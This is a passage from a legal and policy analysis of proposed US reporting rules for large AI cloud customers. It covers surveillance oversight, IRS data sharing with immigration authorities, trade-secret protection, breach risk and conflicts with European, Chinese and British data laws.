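Reformers reply that the government would need a warrant to read an American's messages directly, so it should not avoid one by collecting them through the person at the other end of the conversation. In Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen groups call for a warrant before officials read Americans' messages in the databases. Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, would rather let the law lapse than renew it without a warrant requirement. Reformers have some support from the courts. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the collected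 messages is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting them, and a Brooklyn judge later found that warrantless searches for one US resident's messages had violated the amendment.

Much depends on whether officials would need the warrant to run a search or only to read the results. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) indicates that fewer than 40% of searches return any data. On the 2025 count, a rule about reading results would affect fewer than 3,000 search terms a year:

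7,413 × 0.4 ≈ 2,965

Some of those searches return only details such as dates and addresses, and one application could cover several terms for the same person. Still, officials have reason to worry about the workload, because the surveillance court issued only 278 orders based on probable cause in 2025. The rule looks demanding but workable with exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent, unless there prove to be a great many unrecorded searches.

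In April 2024 the House rejected an amendment to require a warrant on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The renewal bill it passed in April 2026 relied on other controls. According to Banner and Backbone, the bill would have required FBI attorneys to approve searches about Americans, added monthly reviews and made knowing violations a crime.

A warrant rule would not protect the Singapore company, because it would cover only Americans. A law on cloud reports could protect customers of any nationality by requiring approval and a log entry for every search by customer name.

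### Whether purpose limits last

After the Nixon White House tried to use tax records against its enemies, Congress in 1976 gave those records one of the strictest purpose limits in federal law. Section 6103 of the tax code bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from disclosing them unless an exception applies. An official who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years.

One exception lets the IRS give limited information to officials investigating a non-tax crime. The officials must provide the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use this exception to find immigrants for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), including people who had stayed after a final removal order, which can be a crime. ICE then requested information on about 1.28 million people at once. In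 August the IRS gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 of them.

The judges in Washington who ruled on the agreement were largely answering different questions, one about whether its terms were lawful and the other about whether officials carried it out lawfully. In May 2025 a federal judge there refused to block the agreement, finding that its terms fitted the exception, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in February 2026. In November 2025 another Washington judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the sharing because the IRS had not followed the statute in practice. She wrote in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by disclosing addresses without confirming that ICE had first supplied a proper one. That month a judge in Massachusetts also barred ICE from using the data.

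The limit therefore remained in the statute but did not protect the addresses. Congress had written an exception for individual criminal investigations, and the agencies used it for a bulk request. The courts intervened only after ICE had the addresses, and an order to stop using data cannot erase what officials have already learned. Immigrants who had filed tax returns on the understanding that the IRS would keep them confidential could not withdraw them.

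Cloud reports would face the same pressure. A database built to find restricted Chinese customers would also interest tax officials, trade negotiators, and immigration officers looking for foreign engineers. Promises in an agency's policy would offer little protection, because a March 2025 executive order directed agencies to share unclassified records with one another as widely as the law allows. Only a statutory bar would clearly prevent this sharing. The Privacy Act of 1974 would not be enough, because it protects individual citizens and permanent residents, not companies.

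To help prevent a repeat of the tax case, a reporting law could cap the number of customers another agency can ask about in one request, require a judge to approve each request, and make the recipient delete anything it should not have received. A cap would probably have helped most in the tax case, because 1.28 million names were clearly too many for an individual investigation.

### Commercial secrets

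An AI developer may worry more about competitors seeing its data than about prosecutors seeing it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Act covers information about a company's operations and its confidential statistics, which should include its use of chips. Companies cannot sue for damages under the Act, but the Supreme Court held in 1979 that they can ask a court to block a planned release.

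The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to request federal records, but exempts confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information generally qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of confidentiality. Chip counts should qualify unless the customer has already made them public.

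An agency that is considering releasing business information normally warns the company that submitted it. For a cloud report, that company is the provider, which might not object very hard on behalf of a customer that has since left. A reporting law should require the agency to warn the customer too.

Export filings have stronger protection. Under 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), BIS must withhold from the public information it obtains through licence applications, required reports and investigations, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. That protection should cover the customer lists in January's licence applications and the monthly reports under the November rule. But the same section also provides for sharing the information with other enforcement agencies and lets congressional committees demand it, though a committee can publish confidential material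 only if its full membership decides that secrecy would harm the national interest.

A company whose secrets get out has few remedies. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. The ruling helps only if the promise is explicit, and a cloud customer might have trouble relying on a promise the government made to its provider.

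### The risk of a central register

Rules on how agencies may use data do not stop hackers from stealing it. In 2024, US officials discovered that a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telephone companies. That November, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders, and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. Press reports said the hackers had also reached the wiretap systems that the companies are legally required to have.

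Wiretap systems can reveal whom the United States is watching, which made the break-in more valuable to a foreign government. The case does not show that these systems let the hackers in, since the group is known for exploiting ordinary flaws in network equipment.

A central register of AI customers would be similarly attractive to thieves. It would list the companies with the largest clusters, and under Commerce's January 2024 proposal it would also have described how they protected their model weights. A thief could use it to choose a target and plan an attack. If officials had marked the customers they suspected, a leak could also warn those customers.

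Data held by government agencies is at risk from both hackers and insiders. Hackers linked to China stole background-check records on 21.5 million people from the federal personnel office, in a breach discovered in 2015. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people and received a five-year sentence in 2024.

The safest design leaves most records with the providers and lets officials ask them about particular customers, as FinCEN asks banks about theirs. Thieves could still steal one provider's records, but no single theft would expose every large customer. If an agency needs a central list, the list could contain only names and chip counts, and descriptions of security measures could stay with the developers.

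### Who checks the agencies

Outside inspectors found many of the FBI's violations, so the strength of these controls depends on whether the inspectors keep their staff and independence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the removed members sued and won that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The board's April 2026 report on Section 702 still listed Williams as the only member. Staff wrote the report, and no quorum of the board voted on it.

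The report contains useful figures and some criticism, so the board's staff could evidently still examine the programme. But one member is a poor substitute for five from both parties, particularly on whether to recommend a warrant rule, which split the full board in 2023.

The FBI's own audit office has also weakened. The inspector general found that the office had always been understaffed, with more than a dozen vacancies, and that its head resigned in April 2025 as the FBI prepared to fold the office into another division. Justice Department lawyers still review every recorded search about an American.

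None of these bodies would clearly oversee a register at the Commerce Department. PCLOB's mandate concerns counterterrorism, and the surveillance court handles only foreign intelligence applications. The department's inspector general could audit searches, but a president can remove an inspector general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen across the government in January 2025. To depend less on any one watchdog, a reporting law could give the search logs to the congressional committees as well, and end the reporting duty automatically if the agency stopped publishing its statistics.

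## Conflicts with foreign law

American immunities do not protect a data centre abroad from local law. Suppose a Texas server maker plans to ship advanced chips to two data centres, one in Malaysia and one in Germany. Because of BIS's November 2026 rule, it asks both operators who owns their customers, and it will show the answers to BIS on request. Both operators rent chips to the Singapore company whose parent is in Shenzhen. An operator may lose the shipment if it refuses to answer, but may break local law if it discloses too much.

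### Company data and personal data

Privacy law in both countries protects people, not companies. The licence requirement depends mainly on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing power the customer can use. An operator can report both facts without disclosing personal data. The operator may have promised the customer confidentiality, and trade-secret law may protect the size of the cluster, but the customer can resolve both problems by consenting to the disclosure.

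The supporting evidence is harder to send because it can include personal data, even when the customer is a business. To show who controls a customer, an operator may hold a shareholder list, a director's passport or the home address of someone who owns 30% of the parent company.

Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010 lets a business send personal data to a country with similar laws or equivalent protection. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Malaysian operator would probably rely on an exception, such as the person's consent. The Singapore company can't consent for its parent's shareholders, so the operator would do better to send a summary without their names.

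Some countries also restrict the sharing of business information. A French law of 1968 forbids people to give foreign authorities commercial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through treaty channels. Germany has no equally broad ban, but its foreign trade rules forbid companies to declare that they are joining a boycott of another country, with fines of up to €500,000. The German operator can probably say that a customer's parent company is in Shenzhen, but promising the server maker never to serve Chinese-owned companies would be riskier. The EU's blocking statute covers certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but not the chip rule.

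### Sending owners' details from Germany

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone sending personal data outside the European Economic Area to have a legal basis for using the data and a separate ground for the transfer. Breaking the transfer rules can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The German operator would probably cite its legitimate interest in buying chips as the legal basis. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) accept this basis for requests from foreign authorities only in exceptional circumstances. A supplier's commercial question should be easier to justify. But the board also says that a business cannot collect and store personal data just in case law enforcement asks for it, if this is unrelated to its own commercial activities. The operator could probably defend checking who owns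 a customer that rents a thousand chips, but not copying the passport of everyone who rents one.

The simplest ground for the transfer is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023. The European Commission has decided that American companies in the framework protect personal data adequately, so European businesses can send them data without further safeguards. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The operator can use the framework if the server maker takes part in it.

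The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is the third arrangement of its kind. The EU's highest court struck down the first two, in 2015 and 2020, because US surveillance did not meet European standards for privacy and redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains. In the 2020 case, Schrems II, the court objected partly to surveillance under Section 702. It also held that companies using standard contractual clauses, the usual alternative, must check whether the destination country's law undermines the promises in the contract.

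The current framework relies on a 2022 executive order that limits American surveillance and provides for a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, argued that this court is not independent and that US agencies still collect too much data in bulk. The EU's General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. It held that bulk collection needs judicial review afterwards but not prior authorisation, and that the US court provides this review, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. Latombe's appeal, filed on 31 October 2025, was still pending in November 2026.

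The framework has become more vulnerable since the General Court ruled. Scott (2026) notes in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that the framework's limits on surveillance depend on an executive order, not legislation. The US Supreme Court has also upheld the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework. In July 2026 the European regulators asked the Commission to review the framework because of that ruling. Duball reports that a Commission official said at a privacy conference that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side, not government access. That distinction is fair, but the removals from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board affect government access directly. Schrems was preparing another challenge in August.

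If the framework becomes invalid, the operator could use contractual clauses, but it would still have to consider the same American surveillance laws. The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, but regulators interpret them narrowly and regard them as mainly for occasional transfers. One shipment might qualify, but monthly updates to owners' details probably would not.

Individuals can sue too. Satish (2026), in *Third Time's the Charm*, describes a January 2025 ruling that made the European Commission pay €400 in damages for an unlawful transfer, and warns that the ruling could encourage large class actions. At €400 per person, an operator that unlawfully sent details of 20 owners would owe €8,000, so a regulator's fine is the greater danger.

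### When the American government asks directly

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or agency's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. Without one, a company can sometimes still send the data voluntarily, but it needs both a legal basis for processing the data and a valid ground under the GDPR for transferring it outside the EU. EU data protection regulators say the demand alone provides neither.

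Article 48 probably does not cover the server maker's question, because a private company is asking it. Similarly, under the guidelines, Article 48 does not apply when an American authority asks a US parent company, which then asks its European subsidiary, although the transfer rules do.

The German operator may itself also need to apply to BIS if it was already providing the Singapore company with more than 12 million TPP. BIS is not a member of the Data Privacy Framework, so the operator would need another ground for including the owners' personal details in the application. The operator might find it easier to send the same passport copy to a Texas company, which could then show it to BIS, than to send it to BIS directly. It can avoid this problem by leaving individuals out of the application wherever BIS accepts company-level facts.

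Non-personal data has its own rule. Article 32 of the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with European or national law. If there is such a conflict and no international agreement covers the demand, a provider may comply only if three conditions hold:

- The foreign legal system requires the demand to be specific and to give reasons showing that it is proportionate.
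- A court there can review the provider's objection.
- That court can take account of interests that European or national law protects.

A BIS subpoena about one named customer might pass this test. A demand for every customer with more than 1,000 chips would have difficulty passing, because it isn't tied to particular suspects or violations. Even when a provider is allowed to comply, it must give only the minimum permissible amount of data and generally has to tell the customer first, though it can delay doing so if notice would harm a law enforcement operation.

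*International governmental access to data*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator responsible for the Data Act, says that these rules do not restrict exchanges between businesses, so the server maker's question falls outside them. It is also unclear whether Article 32 covers chip counts in a provider's own billing system, since it seems written mainly for data that customers keep in the cloud. It much more clearly covers model weights, at least if they contain no personal data.

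A provider can ask a national authority whether the conditions are met, and may refuse the foreign demand if it gets no answer within a month. If the demand might affect national security or defence, the provider must ask, and the Bundesnetzagentur regards the answer as binding. An American deadline could easily expire before the authority answers.

### China's approval requirement

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The ban covers company data as well as personal data. Fines can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can revoke a business licence.

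The two operators can answer from their own files, because those files aren't in China. Asking the Shenzhen parent for its internal share register raises a legal problem, because the parent would know that BIS might see the register, even though it was sending it to a private company. The law does not specify whether such indirect disclosure is covered, or whether BIS is a law enforcement body when it is only considering a licence. A cautious parent would ask for approval or send only an extract from China's public company register. Neither step would necessarily reveal who owns the Cayman holding company.

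The conflict is sharper under BIS's January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to list certain remote users of data centres in China. The Chinese operator holds that list and knows its purpose. If Beijing refuses to approve the disclosure, BIS can presume denial of the licence because the certificate is incomplete, so blocking the disclosure means forgoing the chips.

The answer for each law depends on who is asking:

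| Law | Data covered | Server maker's question | Direct demand from a US authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's privacy law | Personal | Applies | Applies |
| GDPR transfer rules | Personal | Apply | Apply |
| GDPR Article 48 | Personal | Probably does not apply | Applies |
| Data Act Article 32 | Non-personal, held in the EU | Does not apply | Applies, though billing records are doubtful |
| China's Data Security Law | Any data stored in China | Unclear | Applies to courts and law enforcement |

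### The CLOUD Act

If an American company runs the German data centre, US investigators can seek the data from the company instead. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court ruled in its favour three years later. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is.

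The Act gives investigators no new grounds for demanding data. They still need the same subpoena, court order or warrant, and BIS cannot use the Act to require regular reports on large AI customers. The Act also does not give American courts power over a German company with no connection to the United States, or require a provider to decrypt files it cannot read.

The Act gives providers a narrow right to object. Within 14 days, a provider can ask a court to cancel or change a demand for content if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a qualifying agreement with the United States. The right doesn't cover account records or usage data. A conflict with German law would not qualify without such an agreement with Germany or the EU.

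In other cases, a provider can ask the court to weigh the two countries' interests under older principles. American judges often order disclosure anyway. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the French blocking law did not stop a US court from ordering a French company to produce evidence.

These executive agreements let investigators in one country send orders directly to providers in the other, and each government removes its own legal barriers to providers complying. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. Negotiations with the EU began in 2019.

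Under the British agreement, the UK had sent American providers more than 20,000 requests by October 2024, nearly all for wiretaps, while the United States had sent British providers 63, according to a Justice Department report to Congress. American companies hold much of the data that British police want. But orders under these agreements must concern serious crime and identify a particular person, account or device, so an agreement with Germany would not by itself answer the server maker's question.

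### European evidence orders

The EU has given its own investigators similar reach through its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. A French prosecutor can send a production order directly to a cloud provider's representative in Ireland, and the provider must respond regardless of where it stores the data. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out*, no Irish authority reviews the order first if it seeks only subscriber details. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* notes that providers normally have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Fines can reach 2% of worldwide turnover.

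Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) explains that these orders work only in criminal proceedings. They suit an investigator tracing a cyberattack, but not an official looking for undeclared training runs. Their definition of subscriber data includes billing data, so an invoice showing chip-hours might count. If it does, a European prosecutor could get a customer's chip count more easily than an American investigator, who probably needs a court order.

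The SCA does not stop American providers from giving account records to a foreign government, but it does restrict disclosure of content. A provider that receives a European order for a customer's files can therefore object that US law forbids disclosure, and a European court may then have to weigh the conflict. If the court upholds the order, the provider may have to break one country's law. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found that the Netherlands and many other member states had not fully implemented the system on the day it began.

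### British notices and Apple

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to maintain the technical ability to provide data. The notice can require the company to be able to remove encryption that it, or someone acting on its behalf, has applied. Officials still need a warrant to read anyone's files.

Britain gave Apple such a notice in January 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, a later tribunal document, which set out assumed facts for the case, described obligations covering iCloud users worldwide. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users instead of offering a version it could unlock.

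Washington objected, and in August the US intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups* cites people briefed on the matter as saying that the Home Office issued a new notice in September, limited to British users. Political pressure seems to have narrowed the demand before any court ruled on it.

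The UK government would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a notice. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints ruled that confirming the notice's existence would not damage national security. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* quotes the tribunal's finding that the government had given Apple a notice. Its contents are still secret. Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) records that the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* (2026), Apple argues, among other things, that the government cannot order interception outside the UK or dictate which security features a company offers.

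A cloud provider with AI customers could face the same choice over encryption. If it holds the keys, a notice could require it to retain the ability to use them. If a developer encrypts its own model weights and keeps the keys, the provider has no protection of its own to remove. The secrecy rules also make conflicts hard to resolve. Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president, but not Congress.

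### Could governments agree on common rules?

In December 2022, the EU and the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. It sets out shared principles for access for law enforcement and national security, including a legal basis, prior approval, limits on handling the data, independent oversight and redress.

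The declaration is useful as a minimum description of how these governments say they behave, but much less useful to a provider holding two conflicting orders. It isn't binding, covers only personal data, and doesn't say which country's law should prevail. Britain and the United States both adopted it and still clashed over Apple. China, Malaysia and Singapore are not OECD members.

A binding agreement could do more. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 led to a good precedent. Under the act, foreign banks that don't report their American customers to the IRS face a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. European banks objected that reporting directly would break privacy law. Under most of the agreements that followed, including Germany's, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the IRS.

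A similar agreement for chips could require the German operator to send ownership evidence to the German export authority. That authority would tell BIS only whether the customer's ultimate parent was in a listed country and how much computing power the customer used. The operator would have to report under German law, and shareholders' passports would stay in Germany. The agreement would need to protect any personal data sent to BIS with the safeguards that European regulators expect, such as limits on sharing the data further and a right to independent redress.

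Such an agreement would spare providers most of the conflict, though not all litigation. Belgium's data protection authority found in 2025 that the bank transfers still broke EU privacy law, after a court had overturned its earlier decision to the same effect. Germany would also need a reason to sign. It doesn't forbid Chinese companies to rent these chips, so it would be enforcing an American policy, probably in return for easier access to American hardware. An agreement with China on the same terms is very unlikely.

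### Are customers leaving American clouds?

Foreign customers often say they want to avoid US jurisdiction. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, 10% of foreign respondents in a Cloud Security Alliance survey said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. ITIF estimated that US cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. In a Gartner survey published in November 2025, 61% of technology chiefs in western Europe expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional providers.

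The market figures show much less movement and give little support to predictions of a mass departure from American providers. European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, then stayed at about that level through mid-2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70%. These figures don't measure how much business the American companies would have won without the worries about surveillance, and they end too early to capture any effect of the November 2026 rule.

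Some public bodies have moved away from American providers. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product, after the US sanctioned its chief prosecutor. The court seems to have worried more about losing service than about having its records disclosed. American companies have responded by offering European customers separate clouds with local staff and controls. Those controls may make customer data harder to access, but the CLOUD Act can still apply if the American parent company controls the data.

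An AI developer that moves from an American cloud provider to a German one may put its files beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act, but it will still have to disclose its owners if the German provider wants more Nvidia chips.
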